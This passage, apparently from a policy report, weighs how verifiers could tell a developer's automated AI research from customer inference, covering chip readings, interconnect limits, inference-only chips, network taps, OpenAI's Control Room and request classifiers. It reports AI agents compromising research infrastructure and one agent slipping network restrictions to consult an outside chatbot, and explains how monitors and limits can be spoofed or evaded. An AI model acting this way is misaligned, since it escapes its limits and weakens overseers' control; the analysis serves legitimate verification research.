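A verifier who already knows the conditions learns nothing more about purpose from the readings. If the conditions are also equally likely under both purposes, then Pr(R | research) = Pr(R | customers), and the measurement doesn't change the verifier's odds. A faster sensor or a better classifier can't help, because the readings don't differ between the two purposes.

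The assumption behind the first equation isn't perfectly true. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the energy used in a multiplication depends partly on the values being multiplied, and different texts produce different values. Some models also send each token through a few specialised groups of weights, called experts, chosen according to the token. Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from these choices. A sufficiently detailed measurement might therefore contain some information about the text the chip was processing.

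Readings detailed enough to recover text probably would not make chip monitoring work. A busy server combines many requests in a batch, so their traces overlap. Such readings would also expose customers' data and the developer's secrets, so a developer would have much less reason to share them. Even the full text might not show whether the developer is doing the AI research, since an outside customer may be doing AI research too.

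None of the classification studies tested whether chip readings reveal a workload's purpose. They labeled all language-model inference as the same kind of work, regardless of whom it was for. The argument that chip readings don't depend on purpose is therefore based on how the chips work and has not been tested directly. A useful experiment would run research agents and customer requests on the same model, match their lengths and arrival times, and check whether any classifier could tell them apart better than chance.

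### Conditions that purpose might still change

In practice the two uses won't always create the same conditions. The table lists the differences that might be measurable on a chip and how they could disappear in ordinary operation.

| Condition | How research use might differ | Why the difference may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Agents may use a model that customers can't yet buy | Agents may also use released models |
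| Length of prompts and answers | Agents may reread long histories or large bodies of code | Customers' coding agents do this too |
| Batch size | Agents can often wait, so the server can form larger batches | Agents' requests can join customers' batches |
| Timing | Agents can work through the night | Customers elsewhere are awake, and their automated jobs also run at night |
| Balance of prefill and decode | Agents may read far more than they write | One server can handle both phases for all users |

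None of these differences is unique to research. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes groups of agents that send requests at the same time, with one agent reading a single function and another an entire code repository. That description applies to agents in general and would also fit a bank's agents. Ma and Patterson note that batch or offline inference does not need quick answers, but the same is true of a customer's job to summarise a million documents by morning.

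Whether a difference in request length shows up on a given chip depends on the scheduler. Suppose customers' requests average 8,000 tokens and research agents' requests average 40,000. If the developer keeps the agents on separate chips, each request there needs about five times as much cache on average, so fewer requests fit into a batch. A verifier could probably see the difference, though it might instead come from customers with long documents.

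Now suppose the scheduler spreads the agents' requests evenly, so that they make up 3 per cent of every batch. The average length on every chip rises from 8,000 to 8,960 tokens, a 12 per cent increase. No chip stands out, and a popular new coding product could raise the average just as much. To tell these causes apart, the verifier would need to know the average length of the customers' requests alone, which could be found only in the developer's own records.

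A developer has good commercial reasons to mix requests in this way. Larger batches are more efficient, and agents that can wait can use spare capacity when customer demand is low. Even an honest developer could remove the difference just by running its servers efficiently.

An unreleased model is harder to hide among customer traffic. Requests normally have to use the same weights to share a batch, so agents running an unreleased model need their own servers, at least while that model is running. Shavit's snapshots of chip memory could then reveal a model that no customer uses. But a developer also runs unreleased models to test their safety or prepare them for sale, so finding one would not show that it was being used for automated research. The developer could also move its agents to a model that customers use, though the agents would lose whatever the newer model does better.

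## Network limits and chips that block training but allow inference

Large training runs require much more data exchange between chips than inference does. A verifier can measure that exchange and can also cap it with an interconnect limit, which restricts data flow between groups of chips enough to hinder large training runs while still allowing inference. A newer proposal would build the restriction into the chips. Either measure could make it much harder to train a new frontier model, but research agents would keep running under both.

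### Why copies in training exchange gradients

To train a large model quickly, a developer makes many copies of it and gives each copy different examples. Each copy runs on a group of chips, or pod. At every step, each pod calculates its gradients, which measure how changing each weight would affect the error on that pod's examples. If each pod adjusted its weights using only its own gradients, the copies would become different models, each trained on a fraction of the data. So the pods exchange their gradients, average them and all make the same change to their weights. There is one gradient for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model.

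Copies of a model running inference have no weight updates to average, unlike copies in training. Each pod receives requests as tokens and returns answers as tokens, independently of the other pods. The chips inside a pod still exchange a lot of data, but very little has to pass between pods.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, its gradients come to

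671 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes (TB),

which a pod must both send and receive at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second, which they round to 10^11. For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second, again at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes (MB) a second.

Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much communication.

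Scher and Thiergart had found an even wider gap for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They calculated that a pod of 128 chips needs 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for training and 85 kilobytes a second for inference, a ratio of 1.5 million. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from inference speed, because the Llama calculation assumes each chip processes only about 310 tokens a second. Faster inference narrows the gap by sending more tokens through each pod, but the gap is still enormous.

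### From the "fixed set" to a prototype

The idea of using this gap began in export control. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, looked for technical features that could exempt some chips from American export restrictions. One was the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast connections to each other but are hard to network with other chips. A buyer could use a fixed set for modest jobs but couldn't join hundreds of them into a training cluster.

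Scher and Thiergart calculated a possible limit for international agreements. They considered two techniques that reduce communication in training. DiLoCo lets each pod take many steps alone before the pods combine their changes, and the other technique compresses the gradients. Assuming a hundredfold reduction from each, Llama's 131 GB a second falls to 13.1 MB a second. To slow even that run a hundredfold, they suggested a limit of one megabit (125 KB) a second in each direction, which is still above the 85 KB a second they calculated for inference. They offered the figure as an illustration, since a real limit would need data from developers.

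They also considered pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds different layers of a model and passes intermediate results to the next pod. Under their limit, a very deep model spread over 128 pods could train on about 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Llama's training run processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

A limit this low also needs physical protection, in case someone hides a transmitter inside a pod. A connection of 500 megabits a second, about the speed of a 5G phone, might be enough for the pod to join a distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

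Sarbakysh and Moskvin built their prototype in 2026 under Scher's supervision. It had two nodes, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet. A small program on each node counted the bytes passing between them, and a database sampled the counts every 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran several types of workload and compared the traffic, excluding traffic from the initial loading of each model.

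| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 GB a second |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | almost none, with bursts of 150–200 MB a second |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 KB a second |
| Text generation | about 10 KB a second |

Video generation also stayed below 1 MB a second. Each clip takes so much calculation that the node sends its results only occasionally.

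Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose two alarms, one for traffic above 1 megabyte (MB) a second and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. They also propose 1 MB a second as a hard limit, which would keep their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. That limit is eight times the 1 megabit a second that Scher and Thiergart suggested.

Even so, the limit may be too low for some honest provers. The image model was answering only one request every two seconds, and a server twice as busy could exceed the limit at its peaks. The 72-chip node in the DeepSeek example would exceed it too. Under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol, the verifier proposes a default of 1 to 10 megabits a second, and a prover that can show it needs more may negotiate a higher limit. A prover that wanted to cheat would therefore have a reason to make its inference appear to need as much bandwidth as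 possible.

### How a prover could get around the limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used the low-communication run to test evasion. Each node trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for 500 steps between exchanges. This cut the total data sent between nodes from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a burst at least 15,000 times the traffic of text inference, which triggered the alarm.

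They call this a naive attempt, and a more careful prover would compress the data and spread each transfer over the time between exchanges. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with hundredfold compression, each exchange is 13.4 GB in each direction, which takes about 3.7 hours at 1 MB a second. At ten seconds a step, the limit makes training about 13 times slower if the pods exchange every 100 steps, and less than three times slower if they exchange every 500. Under Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit, these runs would be about 107 and 21 times slower.

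Nobody has shown that a model this large would learn well under those conditions. In the research that Scher and Thiergart reviewed, a model with 150 million weights did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse at 125 steps, and worse still at 500. The hundredfold compression comes from fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, and might not work as well when training a new model from scratch. The limit is therefore a much stronger barrier to known methods than to methods someone might develop after signing an agreement.

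A prover could also attack the monitor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their version as "trivially spoofable", because it is software running on the prover's machines. It also watches only the main network connection, so it would miss traffic sent over a second cable. A group called Amodo has prototyped limits that run on separate networking processors, which could be a step towards equipment that the prover can't alter.

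*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, sets much stricter requirements for checking that chips run only inference. It requires at least one of three measures: accounting for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, wiping their memory every few minutes, or re-running outputs strictly enough to cut hidden channels below 0.01 per cent of capacity. Its author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these levels. Wiping the memory would disrupt a training run, which has to keep its updated weights from one step to the next, but it would only delay a research agent, because the agent's harness can store the session's text elsewhere and resend it.

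Honest inference also sometimes needs large transfers, such as when loading a model's weights. At 1 MB a second, loading DeepSeek-R1 at two bytes per weight would take more than 15 days, and Scher and Thiergart calculate 75 days for Llama 405B under their limit. They suggest opening a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them first.

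The prototype left out traffic from the KV cache, which has to move between chips when a developer runs prefill and decode on separate servers. For the 32-billion-weight model described earlier, a 79,000-token session has a cache of about 21 GB, which would take nearly six hours to move across a 1 MB/s link. A developer would have to keep both stages inside one pod or recompute the cache. The limit would affect long coding sessions most, but it would affect customers' agents as much as the developer's own.

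### Research agents under the limit

An agent that writes 100 tokens a second, at two bytes a token, sends 200 bytes a second. A limit of 1 MB a second therefore leaves room for

1,000,000 / 200 = 5,000 agents

on each node's link. All 30,000 of the agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would need only six such links for what they write. A rack of 72 chips that each produce 5,900 tokens a second, the speed estimated earlier for prompts of 8,000 tokens, could run about 4,250 of these agents, so the chips would run out before the link did.

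Agents also read text, which could use much more of the link. Steinberger's coding agents averaged 2,300 tokens a second. At that rate, an agent whose harness sent the full text with every request would need about 4,600 bytes a second, and a link could carry only about 215 such agents. But the developer could send only the new part of each request and compress the text. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could shrink to less than one bit each, less than a sixteenth of the two bytes assumed here, which would raise the number of agents to more than 3,400.

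A bank's coding agents would put the same load on the link as agents doing AI research. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their method can't distinguish inference on one model from inference on another. It is even less likely to distinguish two users of the same model, since it measures only how much data passes and how fast.

One way governments might pause the improvement of frontier models, described in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is to make companies spend all their computing on inference for outside users. An interconnect limit would help show that a company wasn't training a large model. But the company could break the rule and stay under the limit by moving every chip from training to its own research agents.

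Proposals for international agreements treat this as a separate problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists uncontrolled automated AI research as one reason a government might need to restrict inference, and notes that controls on training matter less once dangerous systems exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would allow inference on existing models but require a further check on any model capable of the restricted research. Because inference needs relatively few chips, that check would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant clusters.

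*The Closing Window* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that monitoring even small clusters for forbidden inference might be prohibitively difficult, and that never training the dangerous models would cost far less. That advice may come too late for automated research, given how much of its research Anthropic says Claude already leads.

### Inference-only chips and the hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a working paper proposing to build the restriction into the chip. The economist Eichengreen, the statistician Fithian and the philosopher Holliday, all at Berkeley, call the plan a "hardwired pause" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that also appeared in English in Mint.

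Under the plan, the United States and China, and ideally other states, would stop producing chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and produce inference-only chips instead. Once enough of these were available, governments would phase out the older chips so that nobody could use them to restart the race. In the meantime, they would have to register the older chips and verify that nobody was training on them. Interconnect limits are one way to verify this.

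In an interview with Nautilus, Holliday says that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training needs. Two obvious candidates are the backward pass and the weight update. But the backward pass consists largely of the same multiplications and additions as inference, so a chip that could run any program could probably do it, even if slowly. The designer would therefore have to restrict which programs the chip accepts, or make the weights impossible to change.

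The start-up Taalas already makes a chip, the HC1, with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B etched into the silicon, so training can't alter them and the chip can't run a different model. *Hardwired*, an article on the company, reports that by Taalas's own measurements the HC1 generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200.

A chip with hardwired weights still has some writable memory, which holds the KV cache and can also hold LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Someone could train an adapter elsewhere and load it, so the model might not behave as it did when regulators approved it. A designer could leave out the adapters but not the cache. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that hardwiring the weights removes the need to fetch them, but the chip must still move data in the cache. Long agent sessions,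 which need large caches, may therefore speed up less than short requests.

Size is another obstacle. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights on a chip of 815 square millimetres, which is close to the largest that factories normally make. At the same density, a trillion-weight model would need about 125 such chips. Today a developer would hesitate to buy so much hardware for a single model that might be out of date within months. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that a pause would remove this problem, because the approved models would stay current for years.

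Holliday says the chips could be set up to run only models that have passed safety standards. What every new chip could do would then depend on which models were approved, and regulators would have to judge a model's research ability before factories built it into millions of chips. A model approved because it was safe for customers might also be very good at AI research.

The case that a pause could work rests on how few companies can make advanced chips and how many chips a frontier model needs. The Dutch company ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German firm for mirrors. Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. Anyone cheating to train a model well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince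 the world that the chips were doing something else. Another part of the case is that a government weighing the gains from cheating would also have to count what it would lose if the agreement collapsed.

A phase-out also answers a common objection to pauses, which is that a large stock of training chips builds up if factories keep producing them while nobody may use them for training. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that unused computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that as computing power grows, a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, even while everyone else complies. In its model of an agreement between two rivals, cooperation lasts less than 32 months when the cost of monitoring is halved, far short of ten years. Retiring the old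 chips should help, because the remaining chips would be of little use for training.

### What approved models could still do

Holliday says that recursive self-improvement through training new models wouldn't be feasible on inference-only chips, whether a person or an existing model was in charge. That seems right if the chips work as intended, but training the successor is only the last stage of automated research. An approved model running on those chips could still read papers, propose training methods, write code and look for errors in other agents' plans, though it couldn't use the chips to train the successor.

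Most experiments would have to run elsewhere too. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Agents outside the preserves could generate ideas much faster than anyone could test them. It is unclear whether small experiments and reinforcement learning could escape such controls, a question Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open for interconnect limits.

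Some improvements need no training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a developer can get frontier-level results from a smaller model by sampling many answers, letting it reason for longer or giving it a better harness. Research agents could work on all of these using approved models. If inference-only chips became as fast as Taalas claims for its small model, an agent could write at 170 times the 100 tokens a second assumed here. Ten years of producing such chips would greatly increase the number of agents a country could run, so the pause might lead countries to stockpile research capacity instead of training capacity.

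The pause would also change how developers work now. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, has said the company's models are in more or less constant training and that people should stop talking about training versus inference. A developer that works this way would have to give up continual updates as well as its next big model. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that governments may lack the patience to sustain such a pause, and might be unable to sustain it without a thorough count of existing chips.

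The hardest objection is that training keeps getting more efficient. According to *Beyond Training*, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years and 410 in five, over the same number of months. That would only match today's frontier, and a cheat would need more chips to pass it. Still, 410 chips would fit into four of Scher and Thiergart's pods and would be much easier to hide than a site like Stargate. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing a paper on how to enforce AI agreements, asks whether every policy breaks down once training runs are small enough to escape detection.

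Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The threefold rate comes from years in which researchers had plenty of chips for experiments, and taking most of those chips away would probably slow progress. Research agents on approved chips would tend to speed it up if they looked for ways to train with less compute, which the pause would allow them to do.

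## Telling research requests from customer requests in data-centre traffic

An interconnect limit applies only to the number of bytes transferred. A verifier could also try to learn each request's sender, its arrival time and the destination of its answer by using a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Requests from research agents and customers often take different routes through a data centre, but the developer can change those routes by rearranging its machines and accounts.

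### Where requests come from

When the programmer at the bank asks about the payments program, the request travels over the internet to the developer's gateway, a server that checks the customer's account and counts tokens for billing. The gateway passes the request to a server running the model, and the answer returns the same way. The request and the answer both cross the site's boundary.

A research agent's request can take a shorter path because its harness may run on an ordinary processor in the same data centre as the model, with text moving between them on internal cables. If the model's answer contains a command, the harness opens a file in the developer's code store or submits a job to the cluster that runs experiments. Only the agent's report to the researcher has to leave the data centre.

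A verifier could compare how much text a site's chips produce with how much leaves the site. Suppose the chips write a billion tokens a minute and 980 million go out. The other 20 million might have gone to research agents, but many tokens written for customers also stay inside. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and a developer may send the customer only the answer. If reasoning made up half of what the models wrote for customers, withholding it would leave a gap far larger than a research share of 2 per cent. A customer's agent can also run on processors rented at the same site, in which case its intermediate steps never leave the site.

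Research requests often enter the data centre from outside. A harness on a researcher's laptop or in another data centre reaches the model over an outside connection, much as a customer's would. A developer that knew about the tap could move all its harnesses out of the building. At 200 bytes a second for each agent, the answers to 30,000 agents would total 6 MB a second, which a good office connection could carry. The traffic would normally be encrypted, so without the keys the tap would record only each message's size, time and destination address.

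A verifier could learn more from where an agent's commands go. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company can let its internal systems read private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, permissions it would never give a customer-facing chatbot. A customer's agent, such as a bank's, has no reason to start jobs on the developer's experiment cluster, so a verifier that saw thousands of agents doing this would have good evidence of automated research.

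However, those connections are made by the harness, not the server running the model, so the verifier would have to trace each request back to its harness through gateways that combine traffic from many programs. The developer could also break the link, for example by having an agent leave its script in a shared folder for an ordinary scheduling program to pick up an hour later.

### Rhythm, sessions and bills

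The best way to test the other differences would be with a log of one developer's traffic that labels every request with its true purpose. OpenAI has published much less detailed information about its own researchers, but it gives some idea of what a verifier would be looking for.

Research traffic might follow office hours in California, but OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday doesn't show whether it does. The figure could mean about one agent per person around the clock, or about three per person in office hours and none at night. By OpenAI's count, a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, so some of the traffic comes in bursts.

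Either pattern would be hard to see in total traffic. If research made up 2 per cent of requests and stopped every night, it would add a few percentage points to a daily swing from customer requests that might already be as large as 30 per cent. One big new customer in the same time zone could have the same effect.

A sudden stop is easier to notice. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provides isolated training environments. Computing for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted. Anyone measuring the company's internal traffic that day could have learned how much of it depended on this kind of work. But such stops are rare. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models took up most of the freed capacity within a week.

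Long sessions don't reliably distinguish research requests from customer requests either, because research agents also need people to intervene. According to OpenAI, over half of the successful research tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In such a session, the server receives bursts of automatic requests with an occasional message from a person, as it does when a software company uses a coding agent.

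How much context a request reuses depends mostly on the design of the harness. If a request contains 79,000 tokens, the average for Steinberger's coding agents, and each round adds 2,000 tokens of new commands and results, about 97 per cent of the request repeats the previous one. An agent fixing a payments program would repeat just as much as one fixing a training script if they used the same harness. Research agents might also share a long opening, such as a description of the developer's code, but so would the agents of any company with a large code base.

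Accounts and bills are more useful, provided the developer keeps honest records. A customer has a contract and pays an invoice, whereas a research agent's use appears only as an internal cost. To disguise its agents as customers, the developer would have to create companies that appeared to buy the service. At the minimum average implied by OpenAI's figures, $940 a day per person, agents working for a thousand researchers would appear as more than $340 million a year in sales. An auditor might well ask what business such a large customer was in, but the developer could spread the purchases over hundreds of accounts, and the scheme would cost it little because it would be paying itself.

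### Who counts as internal

Even accurate records of internal use may not show a verifier which requests are for research, because "internal" describes an organisation's relationship to a request, not the request's purpose. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Read strictly, this definition excludes a publicly sold model even if the developer's researchers use it all day, and includes an unreleased model that the finance department uses for help with its accounts.

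| Request | How the records might classify it | Is it the developer's own AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher at the developer uses its public coding product | Ordinary product use | Yes |
| The developer's finance staff use an unreleased model | Internal use | No |
| A contractor tests training methods for the developer through a cloud company | Outside customer | Yes |
| A subsidiary's engineer sets up an agent for a bank | Internal or customer | No |
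| A university group uses the model to design a better training method | Outside customer | No, though it is AI research |

Steinberger's agents show that these categories are easy to confuse. Their tokens would count as internal in a log sorted by employer, because he works for OpenAI, but as customer traffic in a log sorted by product, because outside programmers use the same coding agent. Neither log would show that the agents were doing software maintenance.

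Affiliated companies also make requests harder to classify. OpenAI has set up the OpenAI Deployment Company, whose engineers work inside client organisations to help them build AI systems. Its stated business is customer work, but a request from one of those engineers could come from an OpenAI affiliate, use a client's account and run on a cloud company's chips. An agreement would have to specify whether the engineer's employer, the account holder or the chip owner determines if the request counts as research or customer use.

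Chip ownership won't distinguish research requests from customer requests. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A developer that wanted to hide research could buy access to its own model from a cloud company that resells it, or pay a contractor to do so.

Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. Kwon and Casper compared European and American rules as of January 2026. California's law on frontier AI explicitly covers internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The European Union's AI Act can cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company might argue that this exemption applies to its research agents, even though a limit on automated research would be meant to cover them.

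### Control Room

Research requests can still carry reliable labels inside a developer's systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them when a safety or security problem arises. It covers data processing, evaluations and sampling rollouts (a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning). OpenAI announced the system in November 2026.

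Raj (2026) describes the steps in *Stopped in 35 secs*. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code asks Control Room for a unique identifier. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this identifier to the inference engine, the program that runs the model on the chips. The engine checks with Control Room and refuses the request if the job is recorded as terminated.

One engine can serve several jobs, and one job can use several models on different engines, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The identifier can therefore be used to tell apart requests that share the same chips, which isn't possible with readings from those chips.

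OpenAI put the check in the inference engine rather than in research code because many teams write research code and change it often, while nearly all research inference passes through a few standard programs. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request until it is working again. Diario TI reports that this rule already applied to all research jobs with frontier models, and that OpenAI planned to extend it to its other research jobs within days.

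A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after an order to stop, because the engines keep temporary copies of permissions to cope with the volume of requests. In that time, an agent working at the pace of Steinberger's would get about one more request through. Deciding to give the order can take much longer. In September, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to consult an outside chatbot. A monitoring model raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but staff weren't sure whether to stop the run and didn't end it until two and a half hours later. The agent's questions presumably looked like any other outside traffic to the company operating the chatbot.

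Control Room shows that a developer can tag research requests on a large scale when it has its own reasons to. If governments agreed to pause some kinds of research, a cooperative developer could use a system like this to stop the affected jobs in under a minute.

The tags may not cover the agents doing automated research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later in November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as three separate settings with different safeguards. A coding agent that helps a researcher write training code might belong to internal deployment, while the model being trained belongs to research. A count of Control Room jobs could then include millions of rollouts but leave out many of the agents that planned the experiment. Even OpenAI has difficulty measuring those agents, and says its figures cover most but not all coding-agent use because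 the tools change so quickly.

Control Room also covers only the research infrastructure. Raj reports that the systems serving outside users are more centralised and already have their own means of taking a model down. They may still share chips or buildings with research. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes an outage in which a faulty change hit a group of control machines that mainly managed low-priority work. Those machines also managed some inference for customers, so API requests failed and ChatGPT's search had problems for about 35 minutes. OpenAI didn't say that the low-priority work was research, but the outage shows that work of very different importance can share the same control machines.

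The software has been shared too. An undated OpenAI job advertisement says that the company's product side built most of its internal inference software and that a research team would extend it. Sharing saves the developer from building a fast inference engine twice. For a verifier, it means that moving a job from research to customer serving may require little more than changing a setting.

### What it would take to trust the labels

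OpenAI built Control Room to stop its own models, so it has good reason to keep the identifiers accurate. Under an agreement limiting automated research, a developer could gain if some were wrong. A verifier would therefore need evidence that the system covers every engine and that each job matches its record.

A verifier would first have to check that every engine contacts Control Room, since one that never does can serve anyone. OpenAI continuously searches its infrastructure for engines started without Control Room or with the check turned off, according to Diario TI. The verifier would have to run such a search itself, starting from an independent count of the chips. It would also need to see the exact program on each engine, because an altered engine could answer unlabelled requests and leave no record of them.

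The content of the label is harder to check. An identifier shows that two requests belong to the same job, but the developer writes the job's description. A job registered as testing a customer product could contain agents designing the next model. Raj notes that every research job involving agents must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe. Inspectors could compare these documents with the code and results of randomly chosen jobs, though the developer approves the documents too.

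The serving side needs at least as much attention as the research side. A developer hiding research would have little reason to register it with Control Room when it could send the requests through the product, which requires no research identifier. The verifier would then also have to check customer accounts to find out whether each buyer exists, what it does and who pays for it.

The developer could send the verifier a hash, or fingerprint, of each day's log. This would prevent the developer from altering the log without detection after an accusation, but not from recording false entries on the day. Proof that a declared model produced a recorded output would also not show whether the output was for research or for a customer.

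People may be a better check on false descriptions than any of these technical measures. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for claims about development practices. Someone has to read and use the results that thousands of agents produce, at least while people still set the priorities, so an engineer would probably know if a model's largest "customer" was the company's own research team. As more of the work becomes automated, fewer people will need to know who is using the model.

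### Separate serving sites

A stricter approach would put customer serving in its own buildings. The verifier would check that a serving site had no experiment cluster, code store or private cable to the developer's research offices. Every request and answer would have to pass through a known gateway. Model updates could come in by a separate, closely inspected route.

This would make the separation partly physical. An agent at a research site couldn't use an idle chip at the serving site without sending a visible request. The number of chips at the research sites would also limit how much inference could run there, and an inspector could count those chips more easily than classify the requests on each one.

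But the serving site would still accept requests from outside, and the developer could send its agents' requests there as if they came from customers. The 6 MB a second that 30,000 agents might need would be small compared with a large site's normal traffic. So even with separate buildings, verification would depend on identifying customers. That may still be an improvement, because companies and payments leave records in places the developer doesn't control.

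Cloud companies that sell access to a model could strengthen this check, because they keep their own accounts and have their own interest in getting paid. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models since April 2026. If OpenAI created sham customers on Microsoft's service, it would therefore pay the full price of their usage and get none of the money back. A verifier could also compare Microsoft's records of who those customers were with OpenAI's.

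Some very large sites already have only one main user. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with Anthropic as its sole or predominant user. That was roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated fleet. But Amazon dedicated the campus to one company, not to one purpose such as research or serving customers. To dedicate a site to one purpose, a developer would have to give up much of its freedom to move chips between jobs.

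Serving customers from separate sites could be expensive. Suppose OpenAI had done this with the half of its fleet that served products in 2025, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and that customers used 70 per cent of this capacity on average. The sites would need the rest for busy hours, but on average about 260,000 H100-equivalents would stand idle unless the company found customers willing to wait for cheaper service. In a mixed fleet, research could use those idle chips. An agreement might accept the waste to make verification possible, but developers short of chips would probably resist it.

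### Reading the requests

If neither the route nor the label establishes a request's purpose, the verifier could examine its text. Scher and Thiergart propose inference classifiers, which they liken to the Trust and Safety filters that online services use to find abuse. The classifier could be another language model that reads a request and its answer and estimates how likely they are to be part of AI research. It would easily distinguish the bank's payments program from an experimental training script.

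High-level planning would probably be the easiest research work to recognise, but it makes up very little of what OpenAI's research agents write. An agent working out why a machine has run out of memory may never mention an AI model. A classifier that read the whole session would have more evidence, but a developer could have the harness divide a project into small, ordinary-looking tasks.

A classifier is also likely to mistake some outside customers' requests for restricted AI research. A hospital might train a model to read scans, and a shop might improve the model that recommends its products. Both would send requests about training data, learning rates and test scores. The parties to an agreement would have to decide whether it restricts such work, and the classifier would have to apply that decision to requests that reveal little about the project behind them.

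Reading requests also exposes what customers and developers most want to keep private. Customers send medical notes, legal drafts and code that could help a thief. Research agents work on the design of the next model, which a rival state would want. Few developers would let a rival state read these requests, and customers might leave a developer that did.

The classifier could instead run inside the data centre and report only totals. Scher and Thiergart discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that could run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's sensitive data. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. A developer that can inspect the classifier to approve it can also test disguises on its own copy until one works. But if the verifier keeps the classifier secret, the developer can't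 be sure that it isn't also searching for trade secrets.

Developers already use models to monitor other models. OpenAI requires this when its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and since August it has also required it for all inference in which Astra uses tools. These monitors look for misbehaviour rather than AI research, but they show that models can read agents' work on a large scale. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent overhead. At that rate, reading every request in the half of its fleet that serves products would take about a tenth of the whole fleet. Reading a random 1 per cent of those requests would take about a thousandth and expose far less private text.

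### How false alarms distort the count

Even an accurate classifier gives misleading results when research is rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of requests are for research, and that the classifier catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 requests, it catches 190 of the 200 for research and wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800. It therefore flags 680 requests, or 6.8 per cent of the total, and only 28 per cent of the flagged requests are for research.

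On a large service, nobody could review all these alarms. The earlier estimate was that 30,000 research agents would send 880 requests a second. If that were 2 per cent of the traffic, the service would handle about 44,000 requests a second, and the classifier would wrongly flag nearly 190 million a day.

The verifier may only want the total, and then it can correct for the errors. Let π be the true research share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The flagged share F is

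F = πd + (1 − π)f,

which rearranges to

π = (F − f) / (d − f).

Here that gives (6.8 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 1.8/90, or 2 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction works only if the verifier knows both error rates. The table shows what happens if the verifier assumes a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, whatever the real rate is.

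| True research share | Real false-alarm rate | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
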